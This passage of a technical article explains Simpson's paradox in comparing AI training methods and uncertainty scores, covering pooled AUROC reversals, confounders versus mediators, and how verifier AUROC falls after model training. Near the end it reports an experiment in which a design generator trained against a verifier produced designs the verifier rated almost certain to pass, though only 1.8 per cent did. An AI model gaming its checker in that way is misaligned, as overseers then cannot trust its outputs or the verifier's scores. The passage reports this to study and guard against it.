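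Colnet and colleagues give a medical example without confounding. The treated and untreated groups each contain 100 women and 1,000 other patients. The odds ratio is about 0.167 among the women and 0.166 among the others, but 0.26 for everyone together, which looks like a weaker effect because it is closer to 1, the value for no effect. An analyst who saw only the three odds ratios might wrongly suspect that the groups were unbalanced.

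The pooled odds ratio can shrink towards 1 like this, but it can't reverse on a shared mix. Odds rise with the success rate, so the pooled ratio is above 1 exactly when A's average success rate is higher than B's. If A wins in every category, its average is higher, so the ratio is above 1.

The winner can change if an analyst averages the categories' odds ratios instead of pooling the scores first. If the invented scores for chat, coding and hazardous requests are treated as success rates, the odds ratios are 1.31, 0.88 and 0.47, where values above 1 favour A. On a mix of 42 per cent chat, 53 per cent coding and 5 per cent hazardous requests, B's average score is 0.21 points higher. But averaging the logarithms of the odds ratios with the same weights and converting back gives 1.01, which slightly favours A. With hazardous requests held at 5 per cent, the two calculations disagree whenever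 chat makes up between about 39 and 45 per cent of the tasks.

To get an odds ratio for a new task mix, one should therefore standardize each method's scores first, then calculate the ratio from the standardized scores. Colnet and colleagues show that this order works for every measure they consider, while reweighting the effects themselves works only for collapsible measures.

### How AUROC compares items from different categories

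AUROC measures how well a score ranks positive items above negative ones. The score might be a language model's uncertainty about each answer, which should be higher for wrong answers (the positives) than for right ones (the negatives). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

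Accuracy averages the scores of individual items, while AUROC depends on comparisons between items. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) distinguishes loss-based measures, which can be calculated for a single observation, from AUROC, which requires a positive and a negative. In a benchmark with several categories, many of these pairs combine a positive from one category with a negative from another, and within-category AUROCs exclude them.

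The formula for the pooled figure follows from how the pairs arise. Write πₖ for the share of positives in category k and p = Σ qₖπₖ for their share in the whole mix. A random positive comes from category j with probability qⱼπⱼ/p, and a random negative comes from category k with probability qₖ(1 − πₖ)/(1 − p). Let dⱼₖ be A's chance of ranking a positive from j above a negative from k, minus B's chance of doing so. A's lead in pooled AUROC is then

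Δ(q) = Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼqₖπⱼ(1 − πₖ)dⱼₖ / [p(1 − p)].

The terms with j = k are within-category comparisons, and the rest are cross-category. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the cross-group version of AUROC to study scores used in decisions such as bail. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out the full sum for two groups, and Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, apply it to the difference between two scores.

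D(q) multiplies each effect by one share, but the numerator of Δ(q) multiplies each comparison by two. It is a quadratic form, qᵀMq, in which Mⱼₖ is the average of πⱼ(1 − πₖ)dⱼₖ and πₖ(1 − πⱼ)dₖⱼ. With two categories it is

M₁₁q₁² + 2M₁₂q₁q₂ + M₂₂q₂².

If A wins in both categories, M₁₁ and M₂₂ are positive, but A can still lose overall. There is a mix on which A loses exactly when M₁₂ is less than −√(M₁₁M₂₂).

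A construction from Movahhedrad and colleagues is a simple example. Two categories are the same size, and half of the items in each are positive. Method A scores negatives 4 and positives 5 in category 1, and negatives 8 and positives 9 in category 2, so its ranking is perfect within each category. Method B scores every negative 0. It scores each positive 1 with probability 0.85 and −1 otherwise, so its AUROC is 0.85 in both categories. When the categories are pooled, the positive and the negative in a pair can each come from either category, and the four resulting kinds of pair are equally common.

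| Positive from | Negative from | A's chance of ranking them correctly | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Category 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Category 2 | Category 2 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Category 2 | Category 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Category 1 | Category 2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| **Pooled AUROC** | | **0.75** | **0.85** |

A's AUROC is 0.15 higher than B's within each category but 0.10 lower when the categories are pooled. A gives positives in category 1 a score of 5 and negatives in category 2 a score of 8, so it ranks every such pair in the wrong order. In general, A's pooled AUROC here is ½ + ½(q₁² + q₂²), where q₁ and q₂ are the two categories' shares of the items, so B has the higher pooled AUROC whenever category 1 makes up between about 18 and 82 per cent of the items.

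Whether this makes A the worse method depends on how people will use the scores. If staff review the highest-scoring items from a single queue, A would send them every item in category 2 before any item in category 1, and B would serve them better. If each category has its own queue or threshold, A is perfect. *Categorical Co-Frequency Analysis* (2019), which predicts hospital readmissions, uses a weighted average of subgroup AUROCs because pooling the predictions would have implied the same cut-off for every subgroup. Pooled AUROC is also hard to interpret when the mix of errors changes, as with verifiers scored on a model's own outputs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) examines this case.

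### Checking every mix

If A has higher ordinary accuracy than B in every category, it also has higher accuracy on every mix of them. This doesn't always hold for AUROC, even when A also wins on every mix of two categories. For example, if the construction above has three categories and B's AUROC is 17/24 (about 0.708), A leads in each category and on every mix of two. On an equal mix of all three, A's AUROC is 2/3 and B leads by 1/24. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that, for any m, A can win on every mix of up to m categories and lose on an equal mix of more than m.

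They also prove that deciding whether one score is at least as good on every mix is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of categories grows, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Exact calculation is still feasible for four categories.

For more categories, an evaluator can test a grid of mixes, but the worst mix may lie between grid points. Movahhedrad and colleagues derive a correction. Suppose all shares on the grid are multiples of 1/m, A's smallest lead on the grid is g, and its largest lead in any one category is b. Then A's lead on any mix is at least (mg − b)/(m − 1). With m = 40, g = 0.02 and b = 0.10, A leads by at least about 0.018 on any mix.

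The problem disappears if each method's scores have the same distribution in every category. An analyst can bring this about by rank alignment, which replaces each score with its rank among that method's scores in the same category. If the alignment is exact, A's lead becomes

Δ(q) = Σ qₖπₖ(1 − πₖ)dₖₖ / [p(1 − p)].

Only within-category leads remain, each with a nonnegative weight, so a method that leads in every category also leads on every mix. In the two-category example, alignment raises A's pooled AUROC from 0.75 to 1 and leaves B's at 0.85.

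Alignment can also destroy useful information. For example, a score may rank every positive above every negative across two equally large categories, one with 90 per cent positives and the other with 10 per cent. Its pooled AUROC is then 1. After alignment, the middle items of the two categories have the same rank, although one is positive and the other negative, and the pooled AUROC falls to 0.68. Because alignment changes the scores, an evaluator should test whichever version will be used.

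### Reversals among real uncertainty scores

Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11,019 saved answers from Stable LM 2 12B, a language model. The questions came from four sets: MMLU (multiple-choice exams), CoQA (questions about a story), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. Each answer had scores from 35 uncertainty methods, which make 595 pairs. They split the answers into a discovery half and a confirmation half, keeping questions about the same story together. They defined the winner of each pair as the method with the higher pooled AUROC on an equal mix of the four sets in the discovery half.

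| | Discovery half | Confirmation half |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose order depends on the mix | 419 of 595 | 422 of 595 |
| Pairs whose winner also wins in all four tasks | 238 | 239 |
| All-task winners that lose on some mix | 62 | 66 |

Roughly a quarter of the methods that won in every task could therefore lose overall. On the confirmation half, for example, the entropy of the model's word predictions beat a distance measure based on the model's internal states by at least 0.087 in every task and by 0.151 on an equal mix. But it trailed by 0.123 on a mix of 52.5 per cent MMLU and 47.5 per cent CoQA.

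These counts include reversals under any possible task mix, however unlikely, so they don't measure how often a real deployment would see one. Some reversals required only a moderate change in the mix. In another pair, moving about 13 per cent of the weight away from an equal mix was enough for the all-task winner to trail by 0.01 in the discovery data, and about 17 per cent was enough in the confirmation data. Every reversal also occurred on some mix of just two tasks, so the harder cases with three or more categories didn't arise.

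Rank alignment removed all 66 reversals in the confirmation half. The team fitted it on the discovery half and used a version that left every within-task AUROC unchanged, so the reversals must have come from how the scores compared across tasks. After alignment, 347 of the 595 pairs still depended on the task mix, mostly because different methods were better at different tasks, which no change of scale can remove.

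The reversals were much less robust to changes in the definition of a wrong answer. The released CoQA labels required an exact match with one stored answer, so a correct answer could be counted as wrong because of its punctuation or capital letters. By that standard, 63 per cent of the CoQA answers were wrong. A more lenient rule for each task changed 676 of the 2,000 CoQA labels. Movahhedrad and colleagues also tried labels from AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement between texts.

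They kept the 62 discovery reversals and their mixes fixed and checked them on the confirmation half. The original winner still lost in 55 cases with the released labels, 20 with AlignScore and 13 with the lenient rules. Only 13 of the 62 reversals held under all three definitions. Full Simpson reversals, where the original winner also won in all four tasks on the confirmation data, numbered 40, 0 and 9 respectively. In the entropy example, the deficit of 0.123 became a lead of 0.216 with the lenient rules and 0.307 with AlignScore. The data are good evidence that pooled AUROC can reverse with real scores, but poor evidence that it often does so when the labels measure correctness well.

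These counts are exact for the saved answers, but claims about a wider population of questions would need much more data. In simulations of the three-category construction, where B truly leads by 1/24 on an equal mix, the team's best confidence intervals detected B's lead in none of 500 trials with 2,000 items per category, 32 of 500 with 8,000, and all 500 with 32,000.

A smaller test on Qwen3-1.7B, another language model, gave a less clear result for alignment. In four of 21 comparisons, one method won every task on the discovery data, and one of these comparisons reversed on the confirmation data, by 0.037. After alignment the deficit was still 0.026, though the 95 per cent interval, −0.056 to +0.005, included zero. The team had fitted the alignment on only 100 questions each from MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA and 30 CoQA stories, which may be too few to match the distributions closely.

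Image classification produced fewer reversals. Movahhedrad and colleagues tested which confidence scores best predict the errors of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. They compared four scores in pairs at three levels of severity, for 18 comparisons in total. When they grouped the distortions into four families, the same score won in every family in 15 of the comparisons, and it also led on every possible mix of the families in the confirmation images.

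When each of the 15 distortion types was a separate category, 14 comparisons had one method that won in every type on the discovery images. The corrected grid confirmed that winner for every mix in ten of these comparisons and left three undecided. In the remaining comparison, the winner lost by at least 0.05 on some mix. Rank alignment didn't change any of these counts, so that loss may have had a different cause from those in the language data. For example, the winner may have done worse on one distortion type in the new images. The four scores are all simple functions of the same classifier's outputs, which probably makes their scales more alike across categories than those of 35 very different uncertainty methods.

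## What if the training method itself changes the mix?

In most of the cases so far, a benchmark's designer or a router set the task mix. But a training method can change the mix too. Users may bring harder tasks to a model they have learned to trust, and a model trained to explain itself gives more long answers. In such cases, the raw pooled comparison can be right and the within-category comparison misleading. An analyst can't tell from the scores and category shares alone whether the training method changed the mix.

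### One table, two stories

Lindley and Novick (1979) interpret the same table in two ways in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*. In the first, 80 patients have a disease and 40 of them receive a treatment.

| Recovered | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

In Lindley and Novick's example, untreated patients have a recovery rate 10 percentage points higher than treated patients among both men and women, yet treated patients have the higher rate by 10 points overall. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor distrusted the treatment and hesitated to give it to women, who recover less often with or without it. Three-quarters of the treated patients were therefore men. A new patient should refuse the treatment, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's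 sex. If half of such patients are men, 40 per cent would recover with the treatment and 50 per cent without it.

The second story uses the same numbers for plants instead of patients. White and black varieties replace the treated and untreated patients, tall and short plants replace the men and women, and a high yield replaces recovery. White plants yield less than black ones within each height group, but more overall. A farmer, who has to choose a variety before knowing how tall each plant will grow, should plant the white one, because 75 per cent of white plants grow tall, compared with 25 per cent of black ones, and tall plants yield more.

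Both stories have counterparts in training methods. Suppose the treated column shows results for a coding agent trained with method A, and the untreated column shows results for one trained with method B. If the men stand for easy tasks, and a router sent most of the easy tasks to A's agent, then B is the better method. But suppose the men stand for tasks on which the agent ran the project's tests before submitting its work. Training with A led the agent to run the tests on 75 per cent of its tasks, compared with 25 per cent for B. If testing raises the success rate, the more frequent testing is a good reason to choose A. An analyst who compared the agents separately on tested and untested work would remove that advantage and wrongly pick B.

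Lindley and Novick distinguished factors that exist before anyone assigns the treatment, such as sex, from factors that the assignment influences, such as a plant's height. They relied on exchangeability, the judgement that a new case is enough like the recorded ones to share their frequencies, and avoided the language of causes, which they thought lacked a good definition. A new patient is like earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment, but a new seed has no height yet, so it can only be like earlier seeds of the same variety.

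### Adjusting for causes but not for effects

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that the difference between the stories is causal and best described in causal language. Sex is a confounder because it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Height is a mediator because the variety affects height, which in turn affects yield. The two causal structures can produce exactly the same tables, so the analyst has to know how the data arose to distinguish them, since no statistical test on the table can.

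Pearl writes do(x) for an action that sets the method to x, as opposed to merely observing that a task went to method x. If the category is a confounder, and the only one, the success rate after giving every task to method x is

P(success | do(x)) = Σ P(success | x, k) P(k),

where the sum runs over categories k and P(k) is the category's share among all tasks. If the method changes the category, and nothing else affects both the choice of method and success, the formula is

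P(success | do(x)) = P(success | x) = Σ P(success | x, k) P(k | x).

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The first uses the same shares for both methods, so subtracting B's result from A's gives the target-weighted comparison D(q), which is −10 points for the table above. The second uses the shares each method produces, so the same subtraction gives the raw pooled comparison R, which is +10 points.

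The second result is the total effect of switching methods, including the effect of changing the task mix. Adjusting for a category that the method changes removes part of the total effect.

Pearl's full rule, the back-door criterion, is stricter than "adjust for whatever came first". The method must not affect the category, and the category must block every non-causal path that links the method to the outcome through something that influenced the choice of method. Some categories that exist in advance fail this test, and adjusting for them biases the comparison. Suppose a company gives a model trained with method A to one department and a model trained with method B to another, and the two departments have equally hard work. Users can flag requests as urgent before the model receives them. The first department flags nearly everything, while the second flags only its hardest requests. A's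 flagged requests then include many easy ones while B's are all hard, so A will look better on flagged requests even if the methods are equally good. The raw comparison is fair here because the departments' work is equally hard, and adjusting for the flag would bias it.

The same label can be a confounder or a mediator depending on where the data come from. On a fixed benchmark, "coding" describes a prompt that someone wrote before either model ran, so training can't affect it. In usage logs, the share of coding requests may have risen because the new model codes well or because the company signed up a software firm that month. Often both happen, and the analyst then needs to adjust for the firm's arrival but not for the part of the change that the model caused.

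An experiment avoids much of this difficulty. If a company randomly assigns each user to the old model or the new one, any difference in what the two groups later ask is due to the models or to chance. The difference in outcomes between the groups then estimates the total effect without adjustment. Lindley and Novick note that random assignment would have prevented the paradox in the medical story.

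Pearl's explanation of why reversals surprise people is more contested than the rest of his account. He thinks people read the percentages as effects of an action, and no drug that leaves patients' sex unchanged can harm men and harm women but help patients as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, who point out that reversals also surprise people when the data are about red and blue marbles in two bags, where no causation is involved. In their survey of university students, only 12 per cent knew that an inequality found in both subgroups needn't hold when the subgroups are combined. The objection may well be right about the psychology, but it doesn't affect the choice between the two formulas. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues themselves treat what to do about a reversal as a separate question.

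### When a win in every category is enough

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage stated the intuition behind within-category comparisons as a principle of rational choice. According to his sure-thing principle, if you prefer one act to another whether or not some event occurs, you should also prefer it when you don't know whether the event will occur. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property before an election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so Savage concluded that he should buy it without waiting for the result.

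The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a counterexample by changing the election to one for mayor. In his version, the businessman believes that buying the property will help the Democrat win, and that a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. He would be glad to buy after the election, whoever had won, but he has good reason not to buy before it.

Jeffrey proposed restricting the principle to events that are statistically independent of the act. Pearl, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, considers this too strict, because it would exclude every study in which people choose their own treatment. He requires only that the act not change the probability of the event:

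P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)),

where f and g are the two acts and B is the event. For training methods, this means that choosing A or B must not change the task mix. If it doesn't, both methods face one shared mix, and the method that wins in every category must win overall, just as on a benchmark. Usage logs with very different mixes don't violate the condition as long as something other than the methods caused the difference, though the analyst must then standardize the scores before comparing them.

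The condition requires only that each category's share of the tasks stay the same, so a method may move tasks from one category to another if it moves equally many back. When the shares change, every category average can rise without any improvement overall. Pearl illustrates this with a joke often attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages would rise if the migrants were below Oklahoma's average and above California's.

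School grades are a real example of the opposite case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose between 1992 and 2002 but fell among students at every grade level from A+ to C. Among students with an A+ average, it fell from 619 to 607. Teachers had become more generous, so students who would once have been the best of the B students now had an A−, which lowered the average of both groups. The overall average is the better measure of whether students' scores were improving.

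### A success rate that falls after an improvement

Consider an invented developer who replaces an old model with one trained by a new method. Users then start to bring harder work.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Mix (easy / hard) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 90% | 40% | 80 / 20 | 80% |
| New method | 92% | 50% | 50 / 50 | 71% |

The new method has a higher success rate than the old one on both easy and hard tasks, but the overall success rate has fallen by 9 points. When both methods are compared on the same mix of easy and hard tasks, the new method has the higher overall rate.

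| Mix (easy / hard) | Old method | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 80.0% | 83.6% | +3.6 |
| 50 / 50 | 65.0% | 71.0% | +6.0 |

Whether the new method caused the 9-point drop in the success rate depends on why the task mix changed. If a customer with unusually hard work happened to arrive in the same month, the method didn't cause the change in mix. In that case, switching to the new method raised the success rate by 6 points on the work users bring now, and would have raised it by 3.6 points on the work they brought before. If users brought harder tasks because the new model handled them better, the total effect of the switch was to lower the success rate by 9 points.

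In the second case, +3.6 points is still meaningful as the direct effect, which is how much the success rate would have changed if the scores had improved but users had kept bringing the old mix. The remaining −12.6 points come from the change in mix, measured with the new method's scores. Changing the mix first instead gives −15 points for the mix and +6 for the scores. The 2.4-point difference between the two splits is the interaction between scores and mix (0.3 × 8).

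Sometimes people want to know the direct effect. In the Berkeley admissions case, an applicant's sex may influence which department she applies to, so department is a mediator and an estimate of the total effect would not adjust for it. But someone investigating whether departments discriminate wants to know how a woman's chances would differ if she were a man applying to the same department. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason for comparing applicants within departments. A developer who wants to know whether training improved a model's skills has a similar reason to hold the task mix fixed.

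The three-category example can be read in the same two ways. If choosing A would bring in the benchmark mix of 60/35/5 and choosing B the deployment mix of 30/65/5, then A's raw lead of 7.05 points is the total effect of choosing A over B. Most people would hesitate to choose A on that basis, because its higher average comes from attracting more chat, which is easier.

A total effect on the success rate isn't the same as a benefit to users. Suppose users bring 100 tasks before the switch and 100 after it. With the old method, 72 easy tasks and 8 hard ones succeed, and with the new method, 46 easy and 25 hard ones do. Users have lost 26 easy successes and gained 17 hard ones. If failures do no harm, and users get no value elsewhere from the easy tasks they stopped bringing, they are better off when a hard success is worth more than about 1.5 easy ones.

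The number of tasks may also change. Suppose users still bring the original 80 easy tasks but increase the hard ones from 20 to 80. The mix is again 50/50 and the success rate 71 per cent, but now 113.6 tasks succeed instead of 80, and 46.4 fail instead of 20. If all successes are equally valuable, users gain as long as the harm from a failure is less than about 1.27 times the value of a success.

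The gains of 2 and 10 points within categories can't settle the matter either. Some users may have started handing over hard tasks that they used to do themselves with a success rate of 70 per cent. The new model succeeds on half of these tasks, so those users could be worse off, unless the time they save makes up for the extra failures. To measure the benefit, an analyst has to calculate something like

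Σ nₖ[sₖvₖ − (1 − sₖ)cₖ]

for each method, where nₖ is the number of tasks that users bring in category k, sₖ is the success rate, vₖ is the value of a success and cₖ is the cost of a failure. Both values should be relative to what the user would otherwise have done. Usage logs contain nₖ and perhaps sₖ, but the values have to come from somewhere else.

Falling success rates mislead people outside AI for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of baseball batters, who strike out more often than they used to. They have improved at hitting difficult pitches and are as good as ever at easier ones, but pitchers now throw more of the difficult ones.

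### Categories defined by the response

Some categories depend on what the model did, such as how long its answer was, what language it answered in, whether it declined, or how many steps it took as an agent. Training can change all of these even when every method is tested on the same prompts. A simple check is whether someone could assign the category from the task alone.

An invented benchmark of 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks shows what can go wrong. The old method succeeds on 90 easy, 60 medium and 30 hard tasks, and the new method on 85, 55 and 25, so the new method is worse at every difficulty. The old method gives long answers only to hard tasks, while the new one also gives them to medium tasks.

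| | Short answers | Long answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 150 of 200 (75%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| New method | 85 of 100 (85%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 165 of 300 (55%) |

The new method leads by 10 points on short answers and by 10 points on long ones, but trails by 5 points overall. This is a Simpson reversal in which the pooled comparison is the right one. The medium tasks moved from the short group, where they were the hardest, to the long group, where they were the easiest, which raised both averages. Doctors call a version of this stage migration, which Pearl also describes. Better detection moves people with undiagnosed illness from the healthy group to the ill one, and both groups then seem to live longer, although no treatment has improved.

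An evaluator may still want to know how two methods would compare if their answers were equally long, for example because the people or models judging the answers tend to overrate long ones. That is a question about a direct effect, and sorting the answers by length usually won't answer it. Sorting works only if nothing else influences both length and success, and task difficulty influences both.

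Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades in research on birth weight. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* reviews a pattern that Yerushalmy first reported. Among low-birth-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked died less often than those whose mothers didn't. Above about 3,000 grams, and among all babies together, smokers' babies died more often. This isn't a full Simpson reversal, but a doctor who looked only at small babies might think that smoking protected them.

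Smoking makes babies smaller, so birth weight is partly an effect of smoking. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* explains why this makes it misleading to compare smokers' and non-smokers' babies only among those born small. A smoker's baby may be small only because of the smoking, but a non-smoker's baby must be small for another reason, perhaps malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be much more dangerous. The comparison therefore sets smoking against worse conditions. Comparing training methods only on long answers has the same problem, because a model trained to always write at length gives long answers to easy tasks too, while a model trained to be brief gives them mainly to hard tasks.

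More elaborate statistics don't necessarily remove the bias. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes attempts to separate the direct effect of preeclampsia, a pregnancy complication, from its effect through early birth. The estimated direct effect on infant deaths is protective, and only the effect through early birth looks harmful. Because preeclampsia is so dangerous, the protective estimate probably reflects some remaining common cause of early birth and death.

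It is better to set the length experimentally, for example by giving both methods the same word limit. Even this answers a slightly different question, since a model may write poorly when held to a length it wouldn't otherwise produce. Lindley and Novick, citing the psychologist Frederic Lord, similarly point out that the original experiment with their plants contains no information about white plants that someone makes grow tall.

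Comparisons can be similarly misleading when a model chooses how much effort to use. Doctors often raise a patient's dose until the drug works, so the patients with the highest doses tend to be those who respond least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the drug-titration paradox. Likewise, a model that reasons for longer when it struggles will have a low success rate on its longest attempts, even if the extra reasoning helps on every one.

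### Training also changes why outputs fail

A verifier often checks only one of several requirements, and training can change how often outputs fail that one. Cieślak and Łubiński study what happens when developers judge such a verifier by how well its scores predict overall success. Let F be the requirement that the verifier is supposed to check, and let M be the other requirements. An output succeeds only if it meets both F and M. In one of their experiments, a model solves GSM8K problems. F is putting the final answer in a box, and M is getting the answer right.

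For the verifier's AUROC, successes are the positives and failures are the negatives. Some failures violate F, and the others meet F but violate M. Let q be the share of failures that meet F (a single number here, not a whole task mix). A random failure then violates F with probability 1 − q and meets it with probability q, so

AUROC = (1 − q)A_own + qA_cross.

A_own is the chance that the verifier scores a success above an output that violates F, which is what the verifier is meant to check. A_cross is the chance that it scores a success above an output that meets F and fails only on M. A perfect checker of F gives successes and M-only failures the same score, so every such pair is a tie and its A_cross is exactly ½. Its A_own is 1, so its AUROC is 1 − q/2. The formula is a simple case of how AUROC behaves when groups are mixed, here one group of successes and two of failures.

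Training raises q when a model learns F faster than M. Across all outputs, q is the share that meet F but fail M, divided by the share that fail M. On GSM8K, this gives (0.42 − 0.302)/0.698, or about 0.17, before training and (0.98 − 0.647)/0.353, or about 0.94, after. Cieślak and Łubiński instead calculate q for each problem and average the results, which gives 0.16 before training and 0.96 after.

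Their second experiment is a simplified engine-design task. F is whether a design can be 3D-printed and fits the available space, and M is whether its mass is close to a target. In both experiments they trained Qwen2.5 models with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

| | Outputs that meet F | Outputs that succeed | Verifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before training | 42% | 30.2% | 0.919 |
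| GSM8K, after training | 98% | 64.7% | 0.506 |
| Engine, before training | 26% | 2.6% | 0.802 |
| Engine, after training | 87% | 9.5% | 0.512 |

After training, the models were better and the verifiers seemed to do no better than chance, but the verifiers were still nearly as good at their own job. On GSM8K, A_own was 0.997 before training and 0.995 afterwards. In four later sets of engine runs, A_own averaged between 0.94 and 0.99, although AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.58. Even a perfect checker's AUROC for F would have fallen from 0.922 to 0.519 on GSM8K and from 0.833 to 0.515 on the engine task.

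Some of the A_own figures are based on little data because trained models rarely violate F. For example, one engine run has an A_own of 1.00 based on 127 pairs of outputs from 11 design problems. The verifier made no mistakes on those pairs, but it might on others. The result for the perfect checker doesn't have this weakness, since its A_own is 1 by definition.

Knowing q isn't enough to recover A_own. Since A_cross can be anywhere from 0 to 1, A_own can be anywhere from (AUROC − q)/(1 − q) to AUROC/(1 − q), within the limits of 0 and 1. For the GSM8K figures, that range is 0.90 to 1 before training, but after training A_own could be anything from 0 to 1. The full range is possible whenever q is at least as large as both AUROC and 1 − AUROC.

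### When the worse verifier wins

Suppose verifier f is better than g at catching violations of F, and g is better at separating successes from outputs that fail only on M. Write Δ_own for f's lead in A_own and Δ_cross for g's lead in A_cross. The overall AUROC favours g exactly when

q > q* = Δ_own/(Δ_own + Δ_cross).

The engine task shows mix dependence, since each verifier wins on one kind of failure. A perfect checker has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, while the learned verifier has 0.966 and 0.519 in one set of runs. The learned verifier therefore comes out ahead when q is above a threshold of 0.034/0.053, or about 0.64. The actual q was 0.970, and the learned verifier led by 0.532 to 0.515. On GSM8K, the learned verifier was worse than a perfect checker on both kinds of failure, so there is no threshold, and the perfect checker led by 0.518 to 0.506.

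The engine result confirms the formula, but a lead of 0.017 might be too small to change a decision. The lead was much larger in GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled with emotions, where F was the absence of annoyance and M the absence of gratitude. A specialist in F had an AUROC of 0.679 for detecting F, compared with 0.570 for a mixed score that also used information about M. On overall success, the mixed score was ahead by 0.681 to 0.442. Cieślak and Łubiński chose this pair of emotions after exploring the data, so the example shows that a large inversion can happen but doesn't show that large inversions are common.

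A score that predicts overall success has the highest possible AUROC for overall success, so developers who select verifiers by that AUROC will tend to move away from a specialist in F. That is fine if they want one score for everything, but it matters when the verifier is meant to enforce a particular constraint, especially if a different model or a new kind of prompt later brings the violations back.

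Comparing two verifiers on each kind of failure separately is valid because the kind of failure is settled before a verifier scores the output. But training the model that writes the outputs affects which kinds of failure occur. A developer who tracks a single verifier's AUROC through that training is therefore making a raw pooled comparison between different mixes of failures.

### Retraining on the model's own outputs

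When AUROC falls, the natural reaction is to retrain the verifier on the model's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a third task, in which models from the Llama and Phi families propose ways to process heart recordings (ECGs). F is whether a proposal is valid and stays within limits on time, processor cycles and memory. They paired each model family with two kinds of verifier, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, for a total of four settings. Before retraining, each verifier detected violations of F perfectly on outputs from the untrained models.

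After training, the models seldom violated F, so their outputs contained few violations for a verifier to learn from. Retraining the verifiers on those outputs, with overall success as the label, lowered the AUROC for F from 1.000 to 0.88–0.91 for the neural networks and 0.52–0.57 for the trees. On outputs from Gemma, a model family not used in the retraining, AUROC for F fell by 0.29 to 0.51. When the retrained verifiers filtered 16 candidate outputs, the violation rate among the chosen outputs rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points, and their success rate fell by 2 to 6 points.

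Using the wrong labels caused part of the damage, but correct labels didn't always prevent it. Retraining with labels for F itself still cut the AUROC for F by 0.235 in the setting with Llama and decision trees. Adding an equal number of outputs from the untrained model, which included many violations, kept the AUROC for F at 1.000 in every setting.

The effect was harmful in all 40 comparisons, but these were ten overlapping splits of the data in each of four settings, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments. Five of the team's six preregistered predictions held. The one that failed was that retraining would improve the Phi verifiers' AUROC for overall success by at least 0.05. The changes were +0.042 and −0.012, so retraining didn't reliably improve this metric, which was the reason for retraining.

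Cieślak and Łubiński also calculated the effect of a rule that retrains the verifier whenever its AUROC for overall success falls by 0.05. The rule would have triggered retraining in all four settings, although none of the verifiers had got worse. On average, the AUROC for F would have dropped from 1.000 to 0.719. A rule based on how well the verifier detects F on a fixed reference set would never have triggered retraining.

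The proposed fix is to test a verifier on violations of F and to keep such violations in its training data. Testing on random failures from the current model requires more labeling as q rises. At q = 0.96, an evaluator has to label about 1,000 failures to find 40 that violate F. Adding random examples when retraining also helps little, because few of them violate F. On GoEmotions, a verifier trained with only eight violations of F had an AUROC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples barely changed this, but adding 80 violations raised it to 0.606.

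If the current model no longer violates F at all, the evaluator can use stored failures from an earlier one. The proposed method measures AUROC on two sets of failures with known and different values of q. If the results are A₁ at q₁ and A₂ at q₂, then

A_own = (q₂A₁ − q₁A₂)/(q₂ − q₁).

With q₁ = 0.2, q₂ = 0.8 and an error of up to 0.02 in each AUROC, the error in A_own is at most about 0.033. An evaluator who can build such sets has usually already sorted the failures by cause, in which case measuring A_own directly seems simpler. Either approach can mislead if the new model's violations are harder to spot than the stored ones. Reweighting cannot correct this kind of change within a category. In one of the team's tests on new data, A_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821.

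A falling AUROC can also be a sign of a real problem. In another engine experiment, the team trained a design generator directly against the verifier. The verifier gave the resulting designs a 0.9999 chance of meeting F, but only 1.8 per cent of them did. Testing the verifier on actual violations of F would have exposed the problem.

The formula is exact, but the evidence for how much the problem matters in practice is weaker. Cieślak and Łubiński measured the harm from retraining, but mainly in the ECG task, where F is a fixed limit on resources and the verifiers are small. They didn't retrain a verifier the size of a language model or use a retrained one in further reinforcement learning. They also don't claim that any AI company runs their full cycle of monitoring and retraining, only that its separate parts are in use. Their repair depends on trustworthy labels for F, which are easy to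 get for a boxed answer or a memory limit but much harder to get for a requirement such as honesty.

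## Which comparison fits which decision?

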